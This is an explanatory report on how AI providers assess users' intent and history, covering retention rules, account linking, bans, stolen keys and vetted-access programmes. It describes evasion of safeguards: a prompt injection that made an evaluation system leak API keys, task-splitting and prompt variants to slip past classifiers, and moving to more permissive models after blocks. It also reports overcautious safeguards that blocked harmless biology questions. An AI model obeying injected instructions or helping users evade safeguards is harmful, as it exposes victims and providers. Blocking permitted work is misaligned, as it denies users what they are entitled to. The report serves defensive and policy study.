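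The researchers also trained a simpler model only to reproduce the annotators' descriptions and verdicts. On the deceptive prompts, most of its errors were harmful requests that it labelled safe, often because it had accepted a cover story. On the real conversations, it also wrongly flagged many harmless requests that contained alarming words. If such a model were adjusted to flag requests more readily, it would miss fewer harmful requests but wrongly flag more harmless ones.

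*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models adjust their answers when the purpose of a request changes. It used 115 tasks, each written in a harmless, a malicious and a dual-use version, and reworded each dual-use version four times without changing its meaning. On average, a model answered all five wordings of a dual-use request safely in only 53% of cases and unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, the safety of its answers depended on the wording.

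Another AI model graded these answers, and its harm scores on dual-use prompts differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the sensitivity to wording still makes it hard to infer intent from a single message. An attacker can try several wordings, while an honest user may give up after one refusal.

None of these studies measures how well models detect what users actually intend. Ferrao and colleagues compare models with human judgements, which could be wrong in the same way as the models, and Uppaal and colleagues wrote the intent into the prompts themselves. Campbell and colleagues know what their users were trying to do, but all the users were honest, so the study can measure only false alarms. Newer models may well score better on all these tests, but they still can't recover a purpose that the user has left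 out.

### Does intent now separate the attackers?

In its September report, Anthropic argues from its hacking cases that AI has given criminals and state groups access to the same capabilities, so the main difference between them is "no longer sophistication but intent". It cites the French-speaking hacktivist, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian espionage group, all of whom built their own tools and used AI agents to attack many victims at once.

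"Intent" here has to mean motive, because all three intended to do much the same thing, break in and copy data. The Russian group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and scanned more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. The affiliates wanted customer records to use for extortion, and the hacktivist wanted to expose a political movement's supporters. Investigators could infer these motives from the choice of victims and what happened to the data, but only after much of the harm was done.

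The choice of victims doesn't always reveal the motive, either. The group that included two students in Changsha scouted foreign governments, which suggests espionage. But Anthropic reports that the operators concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which fits espionage for the Chinese state less well.

A provider that finds a break-in being planned should stop it whatever the motive, but Anthropic's distinction can help the provider decide whom to warn. If the plans name Ukrainian ministries and drone manufacturers, the provider can guess who else is at risk and warn them, perhaps before the attack starts. The provider may know the named targets well before anyone has established who the attacker is.

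Anthropic's claim also compares attackers only with other attackers, so it doesn't help a provider distinguish attackers from penetration testers, students and administrators, who may ask for the same scan of the same kind of server.

### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's biology cases raise this difficulty because each involved working scientists whose research could lead to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic withheld the names of their institutions and countries, and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

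| Research | Possible benefit | Reason for concern | What Anthropic's classifier did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus that affect how it spreads and evades immunity | Vaccines and treatments | Could make the virus more dangerous; planned at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early recognition of dangerous natural strains | Could help to create a pandemic strain | Blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest |
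| How poxviruses disable immune defences | Weakening the virus | The same knowledge could help to strengthen it | Let the work through |
| A catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Could also produce paralysing agents | Let the work through, for the most part |
| Computer redesign of several toxins | Mostly medical, as the user described it | The user had Claude obscure which agents were involved in progress reports | Let the work through, for the most part |

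The chikungunya case began when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute, which led Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that concealed where requests came from and gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

Most of the scientists' suspicious-looking behaviour has an innocent explanation. Anyone in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they are designing a weapon or a vaccine. Military institutes also do defensive research. The vague progress reports are harder to explain, though a scientist might keep a project confidential to protect a discovery or obey secrecy rules.

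A scientist's own intentions may also be the wrong thing to look for. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because their superiors had not told them the programme's overall aim. If a provider had questioned one of them, it could have received an honest and reassuring answer.

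Anthropic stopped serving the users anyway. Its classifier blocked the chikungunya and bird flu work because the content was dangerous, regardless of what the users intended. The classifier was built to restrict information that would help novices make known weapons, and the other three projects fell outside that scope. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic's formal reason for banning the accounts was that the users had evaded its regional restrictions. It would have needed another reason to ban a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country.

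Those restrictions are a poor guide to intent. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. The bans also had limited effect. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days and set the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the resulting papers, which now described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.

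### Judging the answer instead of the person

Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields. OpenAI had already moved some way towards judging the danger of the answer instead. Yuan and colleagues describe how the company trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

A dangerous answer earns no reward, however helpful it is, but the model can still earn one on a risky topic by giving general information or suggesting a safer alternative. Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT and found that it made answers to dual-use requests safer than training a model simply to comply or refuse did. They sorted the prompts by intent to report their results, but they warn that such labels are "relatively subjective".

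General information isn't always safe, however. In tests by Uppaal and colleagues, 58% of high-level answers to dual-use requests were unsafe, slightly more than the 52% of direct answers. An attacker can still learn from an overview where a system is weak. When models first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that in detail, only 19% of answers were unsafe.

For cybersecurity, Linder and colleagues propose ignoring the stated purpose of a request. They would judge it by how much of an attack it would complete, how much damage that attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The last criterion is indirect evidence of intent, since a request that legitimate users rarely make is more likely to be malicious. An attacker can defeat this method by splitting a job into harmless-looking pieces,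 as GTG-1002 did, so Linder and colleagues say providers must also look for patterns across requests.

Judging requests by how dangerous they are puts a heavy burden on honest people who work with dangerous things. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released the model, its safeguards diverted almost all biology questions to the older, weaker Opus 5. Users complained that harmless questions triggered the switch and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. Anthropic defended the caution by citing its own tests, in which the model could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

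In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that its classifier follows. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in testing. The change mainly helps people who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Fable 5 still withholds dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, so it remains least useful to the scientists with the strongest professional reason to ask. For them, Anthropic has a programme that gives vetted users more access. The 85% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining diversions are mistakes, or whether the new rules miss dangerous requests more often than the old ones did.

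Some critics object to companies making these decisions at all. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story on WDBO, quotes the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who says AI companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. The objection applies to rules about dangerous content as well as to guesses about intent. But a company can publish its content rules for outsiders to challenge, which is harder to do with an investigator's suspicion of a particular person.

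### The curious, the undecided and the careless

Many people who make alarming requests have no harmful aim. A novelist may ask how a poisoner would avoid detection, and a student may want to know how a famous computer worm spread. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, includes the example of someone preparing for a camping trip who asks how to light a fire without matches. An arsonist could ask the same question. People who test a model's safeguards are even harder to classify, because they may pretend to be criminals to see how it responds, and they can express malice more clearly than real attackers do.

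Evidence of intent matters less for a refusal than for a ban or a report to the police. A curious person who is refused instructions for a poison loses very little, so a provider can refuse based on the danger of the request alone. Somebody whose account is closed may lose their work, and a police report could do far more damage. A provider needs better evidence of intent before it takes either step.

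Other people haven't decided what they want when the conversation starts. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to cope with a separation, then whether his former wife may move away with their children, and an hour later how to track her car. His first question was probably sincere. The provider would misread it if it judged the whole conversation by the last message, and would miss the danger if it relied on the first. Many of the people who asked Grok to undress women may also have had no such plan until they saw others doing it. Ferrao et al. and Uppaal et al. tested single prompts, so their results can't show how well models detect such a change. Detecting it would be useful because a refusal or a warning may stop someone who is undecided, whereas a determined offender can look for another tool.

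Careless people belong in OWASP's "human, unintentional" category, but their actions can look just like an attack. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) examined 49,943 "skills", add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. It compared what each add-on was supposed to do with what it did, and found at least one mismatch in 80% of them. For example, an add-on might read passwords when its description doesn't mention this. Using fixed rules and Claude Opus 4.6, the study attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it classified to oversight by the developer and 18.9% to hostile intent.

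These percentages are guesses about intent, since the method used the add-ons' code and text, not statements from the developers. They still suggest that a registry that treated every undisclosed behaviour as an attack would accuse many sloppy programmers. Whatever the reason for the omission, the registry could still refuse to list an add-on that secretly reads passwords until the developer fixes or discloses that behaviour.

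Carelessness can also make an innocent customer look hostile. Anthropic says that customers often leave their API keys exposed in public code, apps and websites, where criminals search for them. A criminal who uses an exposed key looks like the customer at first, as the French-speaking hacktivist did. The provider may therefore judge the intent of the requests correctly but blame the wrong person. It should cancel the key and warn the owner, who may not know about the attack.

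## Past activities in the provider's own records

"Past activities", the last term in OWASP's formula, can refer to three histories when the actor is a customer of an AI company. Suppose a man goes to prison for fraud in 2019. In March 2026 a provider closes his account because he used it to write phishing emails, and in April he opens another with a new email address. The history of the April account is empty. His history with the provider includes the March ban, but the provider has to work out that both accounts are his to connect the ban to the new account. His history as a whole also includes the conviction, which the provider can learn about only from outside sources, such as an identity check or intelligence that another company shares.

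A provider's own records cover its accounts and any links between them. These records have large gaps because providers delete much of what customers write, sometimes agree to keep none of it, and often deal with a business rather than the people who use the model.

### What a chat account leaves behind

A provider usually knows the most about people who have chat accounts. It has their sign-up and payment details, the network addresses and devices they have used, and their conversations. Claude's consumer plans keep conversations until the user deletes them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted conversation disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days.

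Anthropic keeps chats longer if its classifiers flag them as violating its rules. It keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. The scores can therefore remain for five years after the text is deleted, and during that time an investigator could see that a chat was marked as dangerous but couldn't read it to check whether the score was right.

Under these rules, the provider keeps more evidence of the kinds of misuse it already recognises. Suppose a fraudster deletes every conversation on the day it ends, and the classifiers miss the scheme. If the provider learns about the scheme six months later, it will find at most the last month of the fraudster's conversations. A hacker whom the classifiers flagged on the first day may have two years of text on file, but the longer record doesn't mean the hacker did more harm.

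### What an API key leaves behind

Providers usually keep API customers' records for a shorter time. Anthropic deletes requests and Claude's replies within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, unless it has flagged them or agreed on other terms. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Google keeps Gemini API records for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. On its cloud platform, Google stores the prompts it logs for abuse monitoring for up to 90 days. An investigator who starts work ten weeks after an attack might therefore find the prompts on Google's cloud platform, but probably not on the other three services unless they had been flagged earlier.

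An API key identifies the customer who pays, and a company may use one key for everything its software does. The key's history is therefore more useful as a baseline for noticing changes than as a record of any one person's past misconduct. If a key has been used to translate recipes for a year and is suddenly used to scan hospital networks, somebody has probably stolen it. The provider can notice the change without knowing who is responsible. But a change may also mean that a legitimate programmer has started a new project, and a thief who scans networks is much harder to detect with a security company's key than with a recipe site's, because the company scans networks as part of its normal work.

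### Customers whose own users are out of sight

If a homework app sends questions from 50,000 pupils to a model through a single account, the provider sees the questions but doesn't know which pupil asked them. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* doesn't apply to personal data that Anthropic processes for such a business. The business is the controller, meaning the party legally responsible for deciding how the data is used.

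OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request. Each user has their own code, which stays the same across requests. The business makes it by scrambling the user's email address or internal ID, so OpenAI can follow a user's requests without learning who the user is. If one user keeps asking for dangerous material, OpenAI can block that user's code. Without such codes, it may temporarily cut off the whole organisation, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. This gives businesses a good reason to supply them.

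A safety identifier is a code that links an unnamed person to their past activity, but the person can easily escape that history. OpenAI warns businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since a new account normally gets a new code. OpenAI also accepts codes that cover only a single session for people who try a product without logging in. Each business makes its own codes, so a person blocked in one app can usually start with no history in another.

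Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a similar system. A platform can create a profile for one of its users, or for a company it resells Claude access to, and attach the profile to requests. The profile can include a country, a scrambled email address and the account status. The platform supplies these details, and Anthropic does not verify them.

Honest intermediaries can pass on such codes. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how a business that reaches several models through Vercel's service can send a code for each user to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But a platform that wants to hide its users can leave the codes out or make them up. The platform that gave scientists access to Claude from blocked countries would have had good reason to do either.

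### Arrangements under which the provider keeps nothing

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier store what they send it. Providers therefore offer some of them zero data retention, under which the provider discards the text after processing each request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company keeps no prompts or answers under this arrangement, except images that may show child sexual abuse.

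Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company may keep flagged text for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention, and that it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Anthropic can therefore have a record of a customer's classifier results without having the conversations that produced them.

A provider that doesn't store text has to judge each request more or less by itself. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. The series is plainly an attack, even though any one of the prompts might look like a clumsy question. Anthropic has therefore required at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models since 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* first listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and now includes the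 versions released in November.

Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept, and both companies have since designed systems that leave the text with the customer. OpenAI previewed its Private Safety Processing on 19 August, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. In September Anthropic announced its own system in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The main arrangements now differ as follows:

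| Arrangement | What happens to the text | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero retention | OpenAI discards it after processing | Results of automated checks on single requests |
| Anthropic, zero retention | Anthropic discards it unless its systems flag it | Classifier results and flagged text |
| Anthropic, default for its most capable models | Anthropic or a cloud company keeps it for at least 30 days | Flagged text, with a log of every access |
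| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer stores it | The category and severity of an alert |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer storage and automated review | The customer stores it | No text, because the customer's own staff review the flags |

The two newer systems let software look for patterns across many requests, but they leave much of the investigation to the customer. This makes sense if a thief has the customer's key or an employee is misusing the model, because the customer knows who should be doing what. It would work badly if the customer were the culprit, because the culprit would then hold the evidence. The companies reduce this risk by offering such terms only to customers they have approved, and OpenAI can still act on the alerts. OpenAI's announcement describes a design and gives no figures for how much misuse it catches.

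As a temporary exception to its rule, Anthropic also lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention in their internal business software until the new system is available to them. Anthropic may have few records of those customers' activity beyond classifier results.

### How providers link one account to another

When a person has used several accounts, their history is useful to a provider only if the provider can connect those accounts. It can compare payment details, devices, network addresses and behaviour, but any of these comparisons can miss a real connection or suggest a false one.

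A shared payment card is strong evidence that two accounts belong to the same person, because few strangers use the same card. But a family may pay for several accounts with one card, and a stolen card connects the account to the victim of the theft. A provider can recognise a device by its combination of browser, screen and settings, which works well for a laptop at home but badly for a computer in a public library.

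Matching accounts by network address produces more false matches. Thousands of students may share one university address, and a VPN can give honest customers the same address as a criminal. This method also misses many real connections, because people who expect a ban can easily change their address. Anthropic found that people running influence operations used VPNs, foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and services that masked where their requests came from.

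Behaviour is harder to change than a payment card or an address, since it includes the work the person came to do. In some of Anthropic's influence cases, users gave Claude nearly identical instruction files in hundreds of sessions. If one of those files appeared in a new account, Anthropic would have good reason to suspect a link to the earlier users, even if the card and address were different.

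However, people can share a method as well as an address. One of the influence operators was preparing a course to teach the workflow, and its students would presumably have had similar files. Free attack frameworks create the same problem in hacking cases. A provider therefore needs more distinctive evidence, such as an unpublished list of targets, before it can conclude that the same person has come back.

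### What a ban achieves

A ban blocks one means of access, removes whatever the user had set up there, and leaves a record that the provider can use if the user returns. It doesn't change the person's skills, money or intentions. Alibaba, for example, moved to a second pool of accounts. A ban may be enough to stop someone who has only one account and doesn't want to get a second phone number.

Action against the people who sell accounts can do more. In 2023 Microsoft acted against the mass creation of fraudulent accounts on its ordinary services, and sign-up traffic fell by about 60%, close to the share of sign-ups that Microsoft or its partners later identified as abusive. This case had little to do with AI models, but people who misuse models also depend on cheap new accounts.

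An earlier ban is weaker evidence of bad intent than it sounds. The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Most of these probably didn't belong to hackers and fraudsters, since Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service and for being created in a country it doesn't serve. Unless the provider considers the reason for the ban, a student in a blocked country who used a VPN to get help with algebra could look the same in its records as an extortionist.

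Some of the bans were mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in those six months and overturned 42,000 bans, so roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. The error rate among all bans could be lower, because people who believe a company has treated them unfairly are more likely to appeal. But some of the other 11 million or so bans may also have been mistakes, since an innocent person may find it easier to switch to another chatbot than to argue.

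### A month on other people's keys

The French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, worked for a month without an account that Anthropic could have banned. The hacker wrote a program that searched public software packages for API keys that developers had left inside, and tested which keys worked. The program then spread the hacker's requests across several keys, so the requests arrived mixed in with the rightful owners' traffic.

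Claude helped the hacker exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and the hacker used the flaw to break into at least four victims' sites. On another victim's server, the hacker hid a program for regaining access and tampered with the backups so that restoring them would also let the hacker back in. At a media outlet, the hacker planted code that profiled the browsers of thousands of readers and searched for the logins of editorial staff.

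Anthropic estimates that the hacker took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases. The databases included records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, payment data, and students' applications, some from minors. The hacker posted encrypted archives of the stolen material on a leak site.

An analyst who applied OWASP's formula halfway through that month would have had no record of the hacker's own to score. Each key was tied to its owner's record, perhaps years of ordinary work, and a score for past activities based on that record would have made the hacker's requests look safer. Because the hacker used several keys, each owner's account also contained only part of the campaign. An investigator could have seen the whole campaign only by noticing that requests from different customers' accounts had begun to target the same kinds of organisation with the same tools.

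Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates similarly used one victim's key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also used it to work on the shop for stolen payment cards.

Anthropic lists three things that criminals gain from a stolen key: something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover. The cover may continue after the key is cancelled. In one scheme, criminals set up websites that imitated AI services and tricked visitors into installing software that stole their logins. When a victim reset a key, the software collected the replacement. Cancelling the key would therefore have interrupted the misuse only briefly, and the records for the victim's new key would soon have shown criminal use too.

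### The theft of keys from an AI vendor

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking extortionist who attacked about thirty AI companies, had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies. The actor took about 26 gigabytes of data from one of these earlier victims and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million by extortion or by selling the data.

The first AI target was a vendor that ran an automated system for evaluating software. The actor inserted malicious instructions into the material the system processed, and the system revealed the credentials it held, including the vendor's working API keys for several AI providers. The actor's tools automatically switched to these keys, and the actor continued attacking the vendor and unrelated companies at the vendor's expense.

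The switch would have made both accounts' histories misleading. The actor's own account would have shown little or no activity just as the attacks were spreading, while the vendor's account would have shown many intrusion attempts. A provider that judged the two by recent activity could have scrutinized the attacker less and suspended the victim. The vendor's keys also worked with several providers, so each may have had only part of the record.

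The wider attacks on AI companies followed, but the actor never reached the unreleased Claude model. The actor also ran software that created verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces and kept them for later use. Those weren't AI accounts, but the practice shows that an account's age and clean record can mislead, because someone may have created it months ago to have a respectable account ready.

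### A reseller that robbed its customers

Some people buy access to Claude from unofficial resellers because it's cheaper or because Anthropic doesn't serve their country. According to Anthropic, criminals supply many of these resellers with stolen API keys, and the resellers replace each key when its allowance runs out. The provider's records for such a key mix the owner's activity with that of many strangers. If one of those strangers was planning a crime, banning the key also affects the owner and the other users, and the reseller gives the planner another key.

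GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, posed as a reseller. It advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The software that customers installed also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Anthropic's records for these customers could show almost the reverse of what happened. The questions they asked through the reseller never reached Claude, so they don't appear in the records. Strangers who had bought the stolen logins sent Claude requests under the customers' names. If Anthropic banned one of these accounts, the customer would lose it because of someone else's activity.

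The customers had taken a risk by sending their work and passwords through an unknown middleman, but looking for a lower price is poor evidence that they intended to harm anyone. A provider that links an account to a known reseller can therefore conclude that the account's history is unreliable, but it learns little about the owner.

### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen access

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' API keys for the Azure OpenAI service to make illicit content. It concluded that thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. In December, it sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court.

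Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) names four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and sold access; and users, who made the content. Much of this content was sexual images of celebrities, made without their consent.

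This division matters when judging people by their past activities. A user who made hundreds of abusive images would have left them on the record of a company whose key had been stolen. The person who wrote the tool might have made no images. The network also used more than one AI company. Microsoft alleged in its amended complaint that one defendant had access to a version of the software built for Google's cloud, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. If so, neither Microsoft nor Google would have had the defendant's full history.

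Microsoft learned a good deal from the lawsuit itself. A court order let it seize a website the network relied on. After the filings became public in January, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some sent Microsoft's lawyers emails blaming one another. One sender claimed that a single relay for stolen access had more than 3,500 users, but may have wanted to make a rival look important. Other members published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

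Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence that the lawsuit deterred people. The reaction shows that the members were alarmed, and the seizure disrupted their service for a time. It is harder to tell whether they stopped or moved to other keys and websites. The lawsuit did let Microsoft attach names to at least some of the activity, which banning the keys would not have done.

Zero-retention terms could make the misuse of a stolen key harder to investigate. Microsoft lets some Azure customers with highly sensitive data opt out of prompt storage and human review. If a thief used one of these customers' keys, Microsoft might know that someone had used it heavily but have few or none of the prompts.

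### No record at all: open-weight models

The developer's record of an open-weight model's use ends at the download, because the developer receives no requests to log, flag or link. Zhang points out that users can also remove the safeguards and pass the altered model on to others without the developer's knowledge.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which may hold a record of their activity. The company can see requests and close accounts much as a closed provider can. The developer may run such a service too, but its bans apply only to that service. A person it bans can download the same model and keep using it.

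The gap also affects closed providers' records. Suppose a hacker asks Claude for help with harmless parts of a program and has a local model write the rest. Anthropic's record of the hacker would be accurate but look innocent. Similarly, the Chinese covert campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead with other models after ChatGPT refused to help.

### How much an earlier ban tells a provider

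A made-up example shows how far a provider can rely on links to earlier bans. Suppose 100 of its 1,000,000 accounts are malicious. The provider can link 20% of the malicious accounts to an earlier ban, but it also links 0.1% of the other accounts to one because of shared addresses, mistaken bans or bans for minor matters.

| Illustration | Linked to an earlier ban | Not linked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
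| Malicious accounts | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Other accounts | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All accounts | about 1,020 | about 998,980 | 1,000,000 |

Attackers are so rare that only about 2% of the flagged accounts are malicious, which is the same problem that classifiers have with false alarms. The link is still informative, because a flagged account is nearly 200 times as likely to be malicious as an account picked at random. But the provider misses 80 of the 100 malicious accounts, including any that belong to newcomers or to people who carefully hid the connection.

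In this example, a clean record only slightly lowers the chance that an account is malicious, from one in 10,000 before the check to about one in 12,500 among accounts without a link.

If the provider automatically banned every linked account, it would shut out about 1,000 harmless customers to stop 20 malicious ones, and some of the 20 would soon be back. The system would also flag wrongly banned customers again if they opened new accounts, because those accounts would be linked to an earlier ban. Automatic measures make more sense when a mistake does the customer little harm, as when the provider watches an account more closely or withholds its most dangerous answers.

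The links make human review much more practical. At 15 minutes per account, one person would need about 255 hours, or between six and seven weeks of work, to review the flagged accounts. They would examine about 51 accounts for each malicious one, compared with about 10,000 if they picked accounts at random.

These results depend heavily on how many harmless accounts have a link. If the share were 1% instead of 0.1%, the provider would flag about 10,000 harmless accounts along with the 20 malicious ones, and only about one flag in 500 would be correct. The share could easily be that high for a provider that bans millions of accounts in six months, many of them perhaps for using a VPN in the wrong country. Counting only bans for serious misuse would give better results.

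A second sign can help a great deal. Suppose half of the 20 malicious accounts and 1% of the 1,000 harmless ones are also scanning strangers' networks. About 10 accounts of each kind then show both signs, so half of the provider's suspicions are correct. This works only if the two signs are largely independent among harmless customers. They wouldn't be in an office full of penetration testers, where everyone scans networks and shares an address with a colleague whose account the provider banned last year.

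A reviewer could often clear up such a case by reading the customer's past requests. But if the provider deleted them after 30 days or never kept them, the reviewer has only the link and perhaps an old classifier score, and may have to ask the customer for an explanation.

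## Past activities known from outside the provider

People outside a provider often know things about a customer's past that are missing from the provider's own records. A security company may have tracked a hacking group for years, another AI company may have banned the same user last month, and the police may have visited the user's home. The provider can learn some of this through published research, tips, identity checks and exchanges with other companies. Each of these routes takes investigators' time, reduces customers' privacy or risks harming someone whom an outsider wrongly accuses.

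### GTG-20006: a group that others had already studied

OWASP's formula works best for an actor like GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. One of the operators spoke Russian and went by "JackPoterz".

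An analyst could describe this actor's capabilities, intentions and past activities. Its capabilities included two families of Windows malware, tools for attacking phones, and a phishing platform that imitated government organisations. Its targets pointed to its intentions. Anthropic identified more than 20, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The actor also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.

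The analyst could turn to published research for past activities. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and changed the settings that direct guests' devices to websites. This sent the guests' traffic to the actor's servers, which hosted pages meant to trick them into installing malware. The actor could pick out Ukrainian officials and drone makers using guest information stolen from the hotels' systems. Microsoft described the same method in a July 2026 report and called it CaptiveCrunch.

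A provider that recognises the method has a good idea of which hotels and travellers to warn. It can also expect the users to come back after a ban, since an intelligence service won't give up just because it lost an account. But a provider could not have predicted from the group's history that the actor would also break into a North African government technology authority and take more than 300,000 national identity records, which have no obvious connection with drones or Ukraine.

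The match with earlier reporting supports the attribution but doesn't prove it, because other hackers can copy a published method. The history is also that of the group, and a particular operator may have joined recently. Someone who hacks for their own government may well have no criminal record in that country.

### GTG-04001: a tip about a radio station

Most of the output from the radio operation in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-04001, looked like an ordinary local journalist's work, but the research project All Eyes on Wagner had reported that the Wagner Group created and funded the station, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017. After a tip from the researchers, Anthropic linked the user to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which the SVR is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

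The user's requests also contained evidence for anyone who knew where to look. The user had Claude write staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operation kept files on opposition politicians, and it forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to quoting anonymous sources.

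The tip took Anthropic little effort to follow up because the researchers had already traced the station's owners. They also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. A provider can't count on such help for most actors, and it needs to check any tip it gets, because political opponents and business rivals have reasons to denounce each other. In this case Anthropic could compare the researchers' account with whatever it still held of months of daily scripts and staff documents. A tip about a user whose text the provider had already deleted would be much harder to check.

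### What an identity check establishes

Research groups don't track most customers, so a provider that wants to know more about them has to ask them. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. It doesn't accept photocopies or digital IDs. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may ask for verification when a user tries to use certain capabilities or when it runs a routine integrity check.

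Passing the identity check is evidence that the document is real and that the person holding the phone is its owner. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who the user is. The check doesn't search criminal records, so someone who went to prison for fraud could pass as easily as anyone else. Anthropic's page also has an entry for people who were banned after passing and want to know why.

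The identity check helps more with future records than with past ones. A banned user can get a new email address in a minute, but needs another person's document and face to pass the check as somebody else. If the provider compares new applicants with people it has banned, it can then enforce a ban on the person's later accounts. Determined criminals will still find ways round this, for instance by paying strangers to verify accounts for them. North Korean workers already get jobs under false identities, and the extortionist who attacked AI companies kept a stock of verified accounts on financial exchanges.

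### Vetting people who do security work

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for more from customers who want help with work that the companies normally block, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI started its programme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the reason that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to attack it. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published in April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and argued that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

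The programme is now called Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a similar arrangement with three tiers since October:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification and a description of the security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of the team's or firm's testing work. The organisation attests that it runs background checks |
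| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | As for Red Team Access, plus authority to test critical systems. Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | For individuals, a government ID check, further identity checks and a physical security key. Organisations go through a separate review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Review of the organisation, its abilities and its planned work |

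Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* is one source for the details on individuals in OpenAI's programme. It also reports that OpenAI looks at signals such as the health of the user's device. Both companies use the verification firm Persona.

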